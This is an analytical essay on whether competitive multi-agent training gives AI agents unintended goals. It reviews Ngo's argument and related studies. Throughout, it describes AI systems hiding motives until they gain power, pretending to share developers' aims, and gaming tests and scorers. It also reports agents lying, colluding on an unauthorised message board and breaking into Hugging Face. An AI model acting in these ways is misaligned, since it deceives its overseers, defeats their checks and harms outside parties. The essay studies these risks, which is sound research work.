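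Others suspect that Qwen had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Another explanation is that the gains depend on how strong the model already is, and that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards can make a model's existing abilities easier to use. In one of its experiments, researchers trained a model with random rewards on meaningless strings of text, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

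If rewarding a model by coin toss can bring out its existing ability in maths, training it on noughts and crosses might do the same, without the competition teaching it anything. Researchers could check this by having the model play the same games but tossing a coin after each one to decide which side gets the +1. If its maths improved just as much, the improvement would not depend on rewarding the winner.

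None of the four main game studies did this. In Liu and colleagues' failed run against a random player, good moves still won more often, so the rewards were not meaningless. Liu and colleagues nonetheless treat the run as evidence that meaningless rewards are not enough. Yuan and colleagues tested self-play against fixed opponents, and Feng and colleagues tested their grades against the original method. Li and colleagues came closest by comparing games with ordinary problems, but they were testing what to imitate rather than the reward.

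Some of the results are hard to explain by random-reward effects alone. Octothinker gained 8.0 points from self-play, even though it is from the Llama family, which mostly did not benefit from random rewards. However, it is not a typical Llama, because it had received extra training to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B-Base also improved on the 2025 AIME, from 6.2% to 13.3%, but Qwen3 is newer than the model in the random-reward experiments and may respond differently.

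The comparison is practical, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) includes it for a model trained on logic problems. The model's average on eight other benchmarks was 49.4 before training, 48.1 after training with random rewards, and 49.4 after training with a reward for using the right answer format. Neither reward reproduced the gains from rewarding correct answers. Training on puzzles can also help with maths. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model trained only on puzzles after its initial training improved from 16% to 36% on a set of hard olympiad problems, counting a problem as solved if the model got it within 32 attempts. These studies make it more plausible that reasoning transfers between subjects, but they did not involve opponents.

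A model can also score higher just by putting its answer in the format the marking program accepts. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) describes a base model that ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and got no credit, because the program accepted only boxed answers. After reinforcement learning on maths, the model gave the same answer in a box and got the mark. On one test, the apparent gain was 30.6 points, but it fell to 9.8 when either form was accepted. Across four pairs of small models, 82% of the apparent improvement on multiple-choice tests outside maths came from format, but almost none did for a larger, 32-billion-parameter pair. In an essay on several reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that researchers often underestimate the models they start from.

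Lyu did not test models trained on games, but the same thing could easily happen to them. Li and colleagues' models, for example, put every move in a box of this kind. Octothinker's largest gain in Liu and colleagues' experiment was 18.5 points on a multiple-choice test. The much larger gain over the untrained model is more doubtful than the difference between models trained on games and models trained on ordinary problems, because both of those groups learned the same format.

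### How far this matches Ngo's prediction

Ngo expected general skills to come from a long curriculum, perhaps supplied by agents competing in a simulated world. Developers have since achieved much of that generality by training models to predict human text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, mostly in maths and programming. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as breakthroughs of this approach. Even the game studies start with models trained on a great deal of human writing, including plenty about poker and algebra.

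The reinforcement stage resembles Ngo's prediction in that developers reward something they don't value for itself. They already know the answers to the maths problems, and they reward correct solutions because finding them requires reasoning, much as Ngo's designers would reward agents for getting food. But a correct answer is a far more direct sign of reasoning than getting food is, and the pressure to reason comes from the difficulty of the problem instead of from other agents, a possibility Ngo allowed for.

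Liu and colleagues argue that competition might become more useful if developers run short of good problems, since experts cannot keep writing them for every new subject. They also admit that someone still has to design the games, and that their models' gains began to level off with longer training. Li and colleagues' automatic game-writing could reduce the work of designing games, but their results also levelled off, after about 1,000 recorded games in the imitation stage.

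Companies have taken some interest in this research. Li worked on the synthesised games during an internship at LIGHTSPEED, a games studio owned by Tencent, and the other studies include authors from Sea AI Lab and the carmaker Li Auto. But the four studies trained small, openly available models with at most about 12 billion parameters, and none describes how a company trained a leading commercial model. Developers can keep such details private, so this research doesn't show whether today's leading models have also learned from games of this kind.

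## The argument that such agents acquire goals nobody chose

Training a language model on poker may improve its maths, but it may also give the model a desire to win. The game studies measured reasoning and did not test for such desires. Ngo's second claim is about the goals agents acquire during such training.

He makes the argument in a few paragraphs of *Multi-agent safety*, by analogy with human history. Over a very long time, evolution gave people general abilities such as abstraction, long-term memory and a sense of what others are thinking. It selected nobody for accountancy, yet people can learn such a job in a few years. Ngo expects agents to develop in the same way, through long training in a simulated world and then a little *fine-tuning*, which is shorter training on particular real tasks. His argument about their goals has five steps:

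1. During the long training, much of the pressure on each agent comes from other agents and not directly from the reward function.
2. Some motives help in almost every situation that arises, such as gathering resources and building coalitions. Training reinforces them again and again, and they become what Ngo calls *core motivations*.
3. The agents then need only a little fine-tuning to do useful work, which leaves little training in which their motives could change.
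4. If a core motivation conflicts with the new work, an agent can do well in fine-tuning either by giving up the motivation or by hiding it.
5. Hiding it takes only one further inference, whereas giving it up means undoing something that training reinforced for a very long time. Hiding it is therefore more likely.

Ngo's example is an agent that learned to amass resources because doing so was always rewarded in the simulation. Its developers then fine-tune it to be a chief executive, and they don't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent might lose its desire for resources, or it might realise that the best way to get them in the long term is to pretend to obey until it has more power. It would look like a good chief executive in both cases, but in the second it would be dangerous later.

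Ngo argues that supervision during fine-tuning comes too late to make the agents safe, even if fine-tuning is short enough for people to supervise closely.

### Power as a means and power as an end

The argument resembles a better-known one called *instrumental convergence*, which Ngo associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Surviving and having resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent will probably seek both. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

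Ngo notes in a footnote that Bostrom's argument applies to an agent that already has goals, while his own is about how training gives an agent goals in the first place. Bostrom's coffee-fetching robot protects itself only so that it can fetch coffee, and it wants a warehouse only if that helps it do so, but Ngo's chief executive wants the warehouse even if it serves no other goal.

The two arguments overlap at the last step. An agent that decides to behave until it has more power is reasoning that power will serve its goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. Doubts about that prediction therefore count against the last step of Ngo's argument, but not the earlier ones. Boudry, who has published on biological and cultural evolution, raises such doubts in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), where he says that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how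 thinking and motivation are linked.

### Conduct that is neither good nor bad

Designers could try to prevent bad motives by using a second reward function to penalise bad behaviour throughout training. Researchers have proposed ways to judge the behaviour of systems too capable for a person to check unaided, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. But Ngo points out that these methods usually assume the agent is meant to do a particular task well, and his simulated world has no task that anyone cares about.

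Suppose that a forager lures a rival away from some berries with a false signal. This harms nobody outside the simulation, and the agent may learn what others believe by learning to mislead them, which is one of the skills its designers wanted, so it is hard to say whether the designers should penalise it. The same goes for the hiders in OpenAI's experiment that walled in the seekers. The Zurich racing drones did not raise this problem, because a crash in the simulator represented a crash on a real track, and their designers knew they wanted fewer of those.

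The problem may be narrower than Ngo suggests. Designers could decide that an agent must never deceive another agent, even harmlessly, because they don't want it to get into the habit. They would then have a clear standard of conduct, but they would not know which motive the penalty had produced, since an agent that loses reward for lying might become averse to lying or only to getting caught. Ngo concludes that oversight in such worlds should aim at good motives instead of good behaviour, and he proposes training agents to obey people.

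### From useful behaviour to a lasting motive

*Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* supports the first step with an argument from Ecoffet and colleagues (2020) that "open-ended" environments create incentives that depend on the reward function in complex, hard-to-predict ways. *Multi-agent safety* makes a slightly different assumption, that most behaviour isn't very sensitive to the reward. If the dependence is complex, a small change in the reward might greatly change the agents' behaviour, but in a direction nobody foresaw.

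Designers would have little control over the agents' goals in either case. If the goals hardly depend on the reward, designers have no reason to look for a better one. But if the goals depend on it unpredictably, designers could try many rewards and keep one that turned out well, provided they could tell what the resulting agents wanted. The hide-and-seek variations fit the second case better, since the researchers did not expect the hiders to wall in the seekers.

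The second step has a gap. An agent that collects stones because they help it get food may behave exactly like one that wants the stones themselves, and as long as the two behave alike they get the same reinforcement. When their behaviour differs, the agent that wants food has the advantage. For example, if an agent has to drop its stones to carry a large fruit, the one that wants food will drop them and score higher. When only food earns reward, wanting food is useful in every situation, including the few where wanting stones is not, so reinforcement alone would seem to favour the desire for food.

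Ngo's argument works better if the prize varies. Suppose that designers use ten worlds, with a reward for food in one, territory in another and so on, and that stones are useful in all ten. A desire for food then helps in one world and a desire for stones helps in every world. Ngo does assume a long curriculum, although his example has only one prize. (An agent could also learn to want whatever the current world rewards, which would serve it in all ten as well.)

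Limited foresight could have the same effect even with a single prize. A young forager that cannot foresee how stones lead to food might do better if it likes having stones, much as a reward for novelty helped Sorg and colleagues' short-sighted birds. Once it can plan, it no longer needs to like stones, but if liking them does it little harm, there will be little pressure to remove that liking. However, Sorg and colleagues supplied the novelty reward themselves, whereas Ngo's agents would have to develop their liking for stones through training.

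Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, suggests other drives that could arise this way. Learning is often useful, so an AI might become curious and want to learn for its own sake. Highly repetitive situations are often traps, so it might develop something like boredom. He also raises the objection that all-purpose drives like these are rather specific compared with all the other goals that happen to correlate with reward in training.

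Even a lasting motive might not be the kind that Ngo's example requires. A forager could pick up every stone it passes by reflex, without ever comparing plans by how many stones they would bring. Such an agent would be harmless as a chief executive, because nothing in the job would trigger the reflex. A motive is dangerous when the agent uses it to choose plans, because the agent can then find new ways to amass resources in unfamiliar surroundings.

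The motive also has to be fairly fixed. People take many of their aims from their parents, colleagues and jobs, and agents might learn to do this too. Such an agent could pick up honest aims in an honest company, but could just as easily pick up bad ones elsewhere. In 2020, Ngo thought the language model GPT-3 was the existing system closest to his picture of long general training, but he wasn't sure it was useful yet to describe it as having motivations.

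### Whether fine-tuning would change the motive

Ngo's argument depends on fine-tuning being short. In a reply to a comment on *Multi-agent safety*, he shows why timing matters by comparing a new task introduced 99% of the way through training with one introduced 20% of the way through. He adds that 99% probably understates how late fine-tuning comes, since the last 10,000 years of civilisation are far less than 1% of the time since the first mammals.

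The length of the last phase matters, but so does whether the agent gets to act on its motives, because training weakens a motive only when it leads to behaviour that scores badly. If the new chief executive diverts company funds whenever it can, the algorithm can correct it each time. If it never has the opportunity, months of fine-tuning could leave its desire for resources untouched. A short period full of temptations might therefore do more than a long one without any. The last phase also might not be short, since in the scenario behind Kokotajlo's forecast, developers rarely start from scratch by 2027 and mostly give old models a lot of additional training.

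Ngo also considers only two ways for an agent to adapt, and there are others. Kokotajlo describes agents that balance several goals and agents that have different goals in different circumstances. He compares the second kind to someone who shares an activist group's aims when volunteering and an employer's aims at work, and seldom thinks about one while doing the other. An agent like this could hoard in the simulation and run a company honestly, without giving up its old goal or pretending. Its developers would still have to worry about which circumstances might bring the old goal back.

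Ngo's claim that hiding a motive takes one further inference holds only if the agent already knows that it is in training, that developers may change it if they dislike its behaviour, and that it will later be able to act more freely. *The Selfish Machine?*, a longer academic paper by Boudry and Friederich behind Boudry's essay, uses the term *situational awareness* for an agent's understanding of what it is, how its training worked and how it affects the world. Boudry and Friederich report that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with this awareness, because such systems will be much more powerful. If that expectation is right, the inference Ngo describes would be easy for those systems.

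Even if an inference is easy for the agent, though, training will not necessarily produce it. This kind of training adjusts many weights slightly, in whatever direction would have scored better. If hoarding slightly less and concealing slightly more would both raise the score, a single update could do some of each, weakening the goal as well as strengthening the inference. But if the agent already conceals its hoarding perfectly, its score has no room to improve and the goal can survive. Ngo's conclusion is therefore most plausible for an agent that understands its situation before fine-tuning begins, and much weaker for one that would have to learn concealment by trying it and getting caught.

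### The precedent of human evolution

The strongest support for the argument comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured only what helped people pass on their genes, yet people have many goals, and few try to have as many descendants as possible. Kokotajlo notes that they care about things like reputation, careers and honesty, presumably because pursuing these tended to go along with genetic fitness or with the brain's own reinforcement. Ngo suggests that genetic fitness was too abstract a concept for our motivational systems to acquire easily.

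Those goals are also hard to remove. An example from Boudry, a critic of evolutionary arguments about AI, supports Ngo here. People have bred cattle, sheep and pigs for thousands of years and would prefer them not to resist slaughter, yet the animals still kick and bleat in distress. Selection for docility came late in their evolution and has not erased a motive that was useful to nearly all their ancestors.

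*Eight claims* adds that competition with other people plausibly gave us many of the traits that would be most dangerous in an AI, including deception, manipulation and hunger for power. An AI trained only to answer questions might be safer because it would not have gone through similar competition.

A reader replied to Ngo that honesty arose from social life too. Ngo's example of building coalitions supports this, since an agent that breaks its promises will soon lose its allies. A simulated society could produce agents with core motivations we would welcome.

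But social life produces such motives only under certain conditions, and often only towards certain others. Another reader quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane on a rare gene that makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one in ten risk of drowning themselves. The rescuer's own child has an even chance of carrying the gene, so these rescues save five copies of it for every one they lose. For a nephew, the ratio is only two and a half to one, and for more distant relatives, rescues may lose more copies than they save. The kinship reward that Rosseau and colleagues gave their agents follows the same logic. Agents might learn to be honest with their allies in a simulation but not with people, who were never part of that society.

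Training by gradient updates also differs from natural selection in ways that could make things better or worse. A gene for rescuing children spreads because the children carry it. In the usual training setup, an agent that helps an identical copy gets no reinforcement from the copy's gain unless it shares in the reward or the copy returns the favour, so designers would have to build this natural source of altruism into the reward. On the other hand, a simulated forager that starves doesn't vanish from the population. The algorithm just adjusts its policy, so a fear of death would develop only if surviving brought more reward. Some training, including that in the capture-the-flag study, replaces losing agents with copies of winners, which is closer to natural selection.

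It isn't clear which biological process training resembles. Ngo compares it to evolution, while Kokotajlo compares it to learning within a lifetime and compares evolution to a company trying out successive models and training methods. Evolution can shape a person's motives only through genes, whereas learning changes the brain itself, as training changes the network. Learning within a lifetime might therefore tie goals more closely to what brought reward. But Kokotajlo points out that most people are not obsessed with their own reinforcement, so neither comparison suggests that agents will simply want what their training measured.

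### Wild animals or domesticated ones

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes a broader evolutionary argument that does not depend on simulated worlds. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three as companies and armies compete to develop them. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he expects AIs to be selfish and seek power. Altruism can evolve among relatives or where both sides benefit, but he doubts those conditions will hold for AIs far more capable than people.

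Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has mostly produced friendly animals, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are domesticated in this sense, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as unimportant for biological theory, but Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread. They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, because breeders can also select for aggression, as an army might want to do.

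Ngo's scenario poses a problem for this reply. Boudry and Friederich mention evolution inside contained environments and say that people still decide which of the resulting systems to launch, change or abandon. Ngo's designers would keep that power too, but they would only set up a contest, and the contest would largely determine which traits succeeded, whereas a dog breeder picks the traits. Boudry describes an extreme version of such a contest, Pedro Domingos's imaginary "Robotic Park", in which millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of a factory and the winners make more robots like themselves. Boudry calls this a very bad idea even though people own the wall. Ngo's foragers are somewhere between these robots and dogs, because their designers write the reward but much of the pressure on each forager comes from the others.

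Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that an intelligent agent might understand what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. They agree that a selfish agent with situational awareness would probably do so, but say the objection threatens to be circular, because the agent must already be selfish to deceive. This does not refute Ngo, whose agents would acquire their motives in the simulation before anyone began selecting for good conduct. Boudry and Friederich also argue that a Darwinian process could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. In Ngo's world, selfishness could build up even if designers noticed it, because nobody would have a reason to object to an agent that hoards virtual stones.

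Boudry argues that even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish AI, because customers don't want it. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, since passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Governments would not want weapons that turn on their makers either. The airline comparison works best for faults that customers can see, such as crashes. But Ngo's two chief executives would give equally good service as long as the dishonest one kept up the pretence.

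The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raise another objection to the comparison with breeding in a 2026 paper. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders have selected animals and plants for traits that do not affect people's ability to control the organisms' reproduction. Developers will probably select AI for greater cognitive capacity, which may erode people's control over its reproduction. This applies directly to Ngo's designers, who run the simulation to get more intelligent agents.

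In his response for Quillette, Boudry says Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close we are to losing control of AI evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they point out that he agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, and they appeal to the principle that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay precautions against serious or irreversible damage. The disagreement is mostly about AI systems that reproduce without human control, but Ngo's agents could acquire unwanted goals long before people lost control of which agents to copy.

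### What else training might instil

Instead of resources and coalitions, the agents might come to want the proxy reward's own object, which in Ngo's example is virtual food. This is the simplest alternative. As a chief executive, such an agent might steer the company towards whatever in the real world seemed most like food to it, and instrumental convergence suggests that it would want power for that purpose. It might not be safe, but the designers would have written down its goal, so their choice of proxy would matter a great deal, contrary to what Ngo supposes.

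Agents could also learn to want something that merely accompanied the reward. Kokotajlo calls such goals "proxies", which is a different use of the word from a proxy reward. He imagines an AI that trains on thousands of computer games and comes to want score counters to go up. A shiny counter later added to its office messaging software would distract it from its work. A foraging agent might similarly want to stay near the berry bushes, and could be of little use or danger anywhere else.

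Agents may instead want reward itself, or a high score on whatever measure training uses. Kokotajlo's main argument is that an agent with any other aim will sometimes score lower than one that cares only about its score, and training will then push it towards caring about the score. A forager of this kind would have no particular interest in food. During fine-tuning, it would do whatever its supervisors rated highly, including misleading them if that worked. It would behave much like Ngo's dishonest chief executive, but to get high ratings rather than to hoard resources later.

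Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which Kokotajlo lists as further reading on this possibility, takes the opposing view. Reinforcement strengthens whatever led to reward, whether or not the agent has a concept of reward. A forager that has never thought about its own training could learn to pursue food, stones or allies, and would have no obvious reason to start wanting a number in the training program. Kokotajlo gives several other objections. The score and the agent's goal may conflict too rarely in training to matter. It is also unclear what an agent that wants reward would do once training ends and no more reward is coming.

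The table applies these accounts to Ngo's example.

| What the agent comes to want | What it might do as a chief executive |
|---|---|
| Virtual food | Steer the company towards whatever it takes to be food |
| Something that accompanied the reward, such as a rising score | Work normally until a score counter distracts it |
| Resources and allies | Behave well at first and hoard later |
| Reward itself | Do whatever its supervisors rate highly |
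| Different things in different settings | Manage as fine-tuning taught it, until something triggers an older goal |

Kokotajlo and two colleagues working on the same forecast estimated how likely various goals are to feature prominently in Agent-3, the AI system in their scenario. Their estimates for reward differed by up to a factor of ten, at 50%, 5% and 20%. For a category that combines things that accompanied the reward with all-purpose drives such as gaining resources, they gave 50%, 80% and 50%. The figures can add up to more than 100% because an agent can have several goals. All three thought it at least 80% likely that the system would have different goals in different circumstances.

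Agent-3 also has more opportunity than a forager to learn to care about what its developers want. Its training includes real research and coding, and other AI systems judge part of its behaviour against written principles. Doing what its developers intend will often earn it reward, so it could come to want that. The three forecasters put the chance of this at 15%, 30% and 40%. In Ngo's simulation, the developers' intentions have nothing to do with how much food an agent gathers. Unless people take part in the simulation in some way, an agent there can't learn to care about what they want until fine-tuning begins.

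## What trained models show about the goals they acquire

Researchers have tested whether training can give agents goals their designers did not intend, first with small agents playing video games and more recently with language models. The small agents provide the clearest evidence, although they played alone. The language models are closer to the systems Ngo had in mind, but most of these experiments rewarded something other than competing or cooperating.

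### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was at the far right, next to a wall, in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

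This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. In training, going right and going for the coin earned exactly the same reward, so more practice on the same levels could not have favoured one over the other, and the agent learned whichever goal was easier to learn.

The agent did collect some coins, because they were often on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) later reran the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But the baseline for coins collected in passing was 55.50%, and the small difference could just mean the agent was good at staying alive.

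The algorithm trained a policy and a "critic" that predicted future reward, and the same reward gave them different goals, neither of which was the coin. The policy had learned to go right. The critic gave its highest predictions near the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, away from where the critic's predictions were highest.

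Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has simply lost its skills. It compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals. The second is its probability if the agent is following some fixed behaviour $d$ with no goal. The weights $\eta$ are how plausible each goal or behaviour was beforehand. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is larger than the second. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that had memorised its moves and got stuck.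 The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, and the researchers say it does not naturally fit systems of several agents.

The coin problem was easy to fix. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere. A similar fix was less effective in a maze where a mouse had learned to go to the top right corner instead of a piece of cheese. The mouse kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Such fixes also require designers to know which goal they want and what an agent might confuse it with. Ngo's designers don't particularly want their agents to care about virtual food, so they might have no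 reason to check whether they do.

Another of the games comes closer to Ngo's idea of a core motivation. The agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. It had learned to pursue a means beyond the point where it was useful, as Ngo expects agents to do with resources.

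This also helps with the gap in Ngo's argument about why training would favour wanting stones over wanting food. In training, collecting keys almost never got in the way of opening chests, so there was little pressure against wanting keys for themselves. But the agent may have had only a simple habit of moving towards keys, which is very different from planning how to amass resources, as the chief executive does. It sometimes tried to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

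### Rewards for beating rivals and helping partners

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over an audience. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product. Twenty customers, simulated by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, chose between them, and the model trained on the pitch that most preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The other tasks were writing campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful.

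Training generally made the models' messages more popular, but only by a few percentage points. In sales, the simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained model's 55.9% of the time, and people preferred them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misconduct before and after the second version of the training.

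| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

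Nine of the ten rates rose. In one sales pitch, a trained model said a case was made of silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, a model raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as the 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, but most of the absolute changes are small. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about four pitches out of 1,024, and its pitches were hardly more popular than before. The labels are reasonably reliable, since human checkers agreed with 18 of 20 for four of the five kinds of misconduct and 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement.

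The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, education and income instead of life stories. Averaged over both models and both versions of the training, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%. Disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

The competition in this experiment was also very limited. The rival pitches were two drafts by the same model, and neither could respond to the other. A lone writer who showed two drafts to a focus group and kept the favourite would face much the same pressure. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so the results don't show how much misconduct would have increased if the winning draft had been chosen at random.

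*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a more realistic contest called Vending Bench Arena, in which AI models run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson describes how Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and withheld refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist adversarial agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8. This is better evidence that training was responsible, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of training. The misconduct also occurred in a business contest much like the tasks a business-trained model would have practised.

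These results also do not establish what goals the models acquired. The model that invented the silicone case might have acquired the goal of selling more cases, or it might only have learned that pitches with specific details tend to win. Inventing details even when nobody was choosing between its answers would suggest a more general change, but El and Zou measured misconduct only in the tasks they had trained the models on. The same question is open for Piche and colleagues' model that lied about the rules of rock-paper-scissors, because they did not test its honesty outside the game.

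There is less evidence about cooperation. The models that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards stayed generous even to a selfish partner, but this was in the same game they had been trained on.

### Rewards that a model earns alone

The strongest evidence that a narrow reward can change a model's broader behavior comes from training without rivals or partners. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) builds on this work.

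To reproduce this, Jose and Stastny gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the outputs the tests checked for, and its instructions included hints about both tricks. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it ended up doing so almost every time.

The researchers then tested for misconduct in other settings. One scenario tested whether the model, acting as an assistant at a trading firm, would frame somebody after learning that the firm would expand its AI program if one more human manager was caught breaking the rules. In another, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misaligned AI. An automated auditor also talked with the model to test for deception and willingness to help with harmful requests. The overall misconduct score rose as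 the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and models trained on a version of the environment without the loopholes also had lower scores. The increase therefore came from learning to cheat and not simply from more reinforcement learning.

The wider effect disappeared when the instructions described cheating as acceptable. These models cheated too, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. The same reward and the same tricks had different effects on the model's wider conduct, depending on what the cheating meant in context. (This effect is not entirely settled. Misconduct after cheating has been less consistent in some other open models, and Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from describing cheating as acceptable.)

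They suggest that the model had already learned to associate cheating with bad character from the text it first trained on. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, they trained the model on about 19,000 invented documents that described cheating AI systems as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. When this model then learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist answers to moral questions much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

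This makes it harder to apply the findings to Ngo's agents. A language model that deceives an opponent in a game may connect its behaviour with what people have written about liars. An agent trained only in a simulated orchard has no such associations, so it might learn nothing about honesty in general from sending false signals. But it also could not learn from its instructions that the deception was only part of a game.

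Pleasing a user is another reward that a model can earn without rivals. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three settings: a life coach, a general adviser and a chatbot discussing politics. Another model predicted how satisfied the user would be, and that prediction was the reward. Half the users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful advice or flattery of their political views. A third model scored how harmfully each answer exploited the user, from 1 to 10. The researchers then measured the gap between gameable ($G$) and other ($NG$) users at each training step $t$:

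$$\text{HEX}_{\text{gap}}(t) = \text{HEX}_{G}(t) - \text{HEX}_{NG}(t)$$

A large gap means the model singles out the users it can exploit. One trained model replied "Go for it!" to an aspiring fashion model who wanted to smoke to stay thin, but advised a stressed new parent to see a healthcare provider.

Larger models had smaller gaps as life coaches but larger gaps in the other two settings. The rank correlation between a model's size and its largest gap was −0.84 for the life coach, 0.81 for the adviser and 0.72 for politics. (A value of −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every increase in size, and 1 would mean that it grew with every increase.) Eshuijs and colleagues relate this to the models' safety training, but models of different sizes also differ in ability. Based on further experiments, they attribute the reversal to features of the settings, such as the role the model played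 and whether it had to infer which users were gameable.

The life coaches also show that the reward did not force models to do harm, since larger models got high ratings with much less harmful advice. In all three settings the reward was a user's predicted satisfaction, but its effects depended on the model and the situation. These results fit better with the argument that rewards shape behaviour in complex ways than with the idea that they hardly matter. Designers would also struggle to predict the effects. Most standard safety tests failed to identify the models that would become exploitative, although a test of sycophancy worked well for the general adviser.

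### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the tasks. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

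The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted answers to particular tasks, or access to shared computers and accounts. Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the group. The investigators found few cases in which the agents seemed to want to deceive people.

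The agents' interest in the scorer suggests that they cared about getting a high score, one of the possible goals Kokotajlo described. They do not seem to have wanted resources for their own sake, since they sought computers and accounts to help them cheat. But an agent that only wanted to finish its task might also investigate the scorer once it believed the task was impossible. An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence about its plan, but it may not show what training made the agent value.

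Anderson draws four lessons from this and other recent incidents. Agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Many copies of a model can go wrong together in the same situation, even if they have no hidden goal that they pursue everywhere. Groups of rogue agents may come to have more ambitious goals than their members, because agents with ambitious goals need help more. And developers will have to encourage useful cooperation without encouraging collusion or conflict. Anderson admits that the incident is mixed evidence for the third lesson, since the agents never moved on from trying to pass their test.

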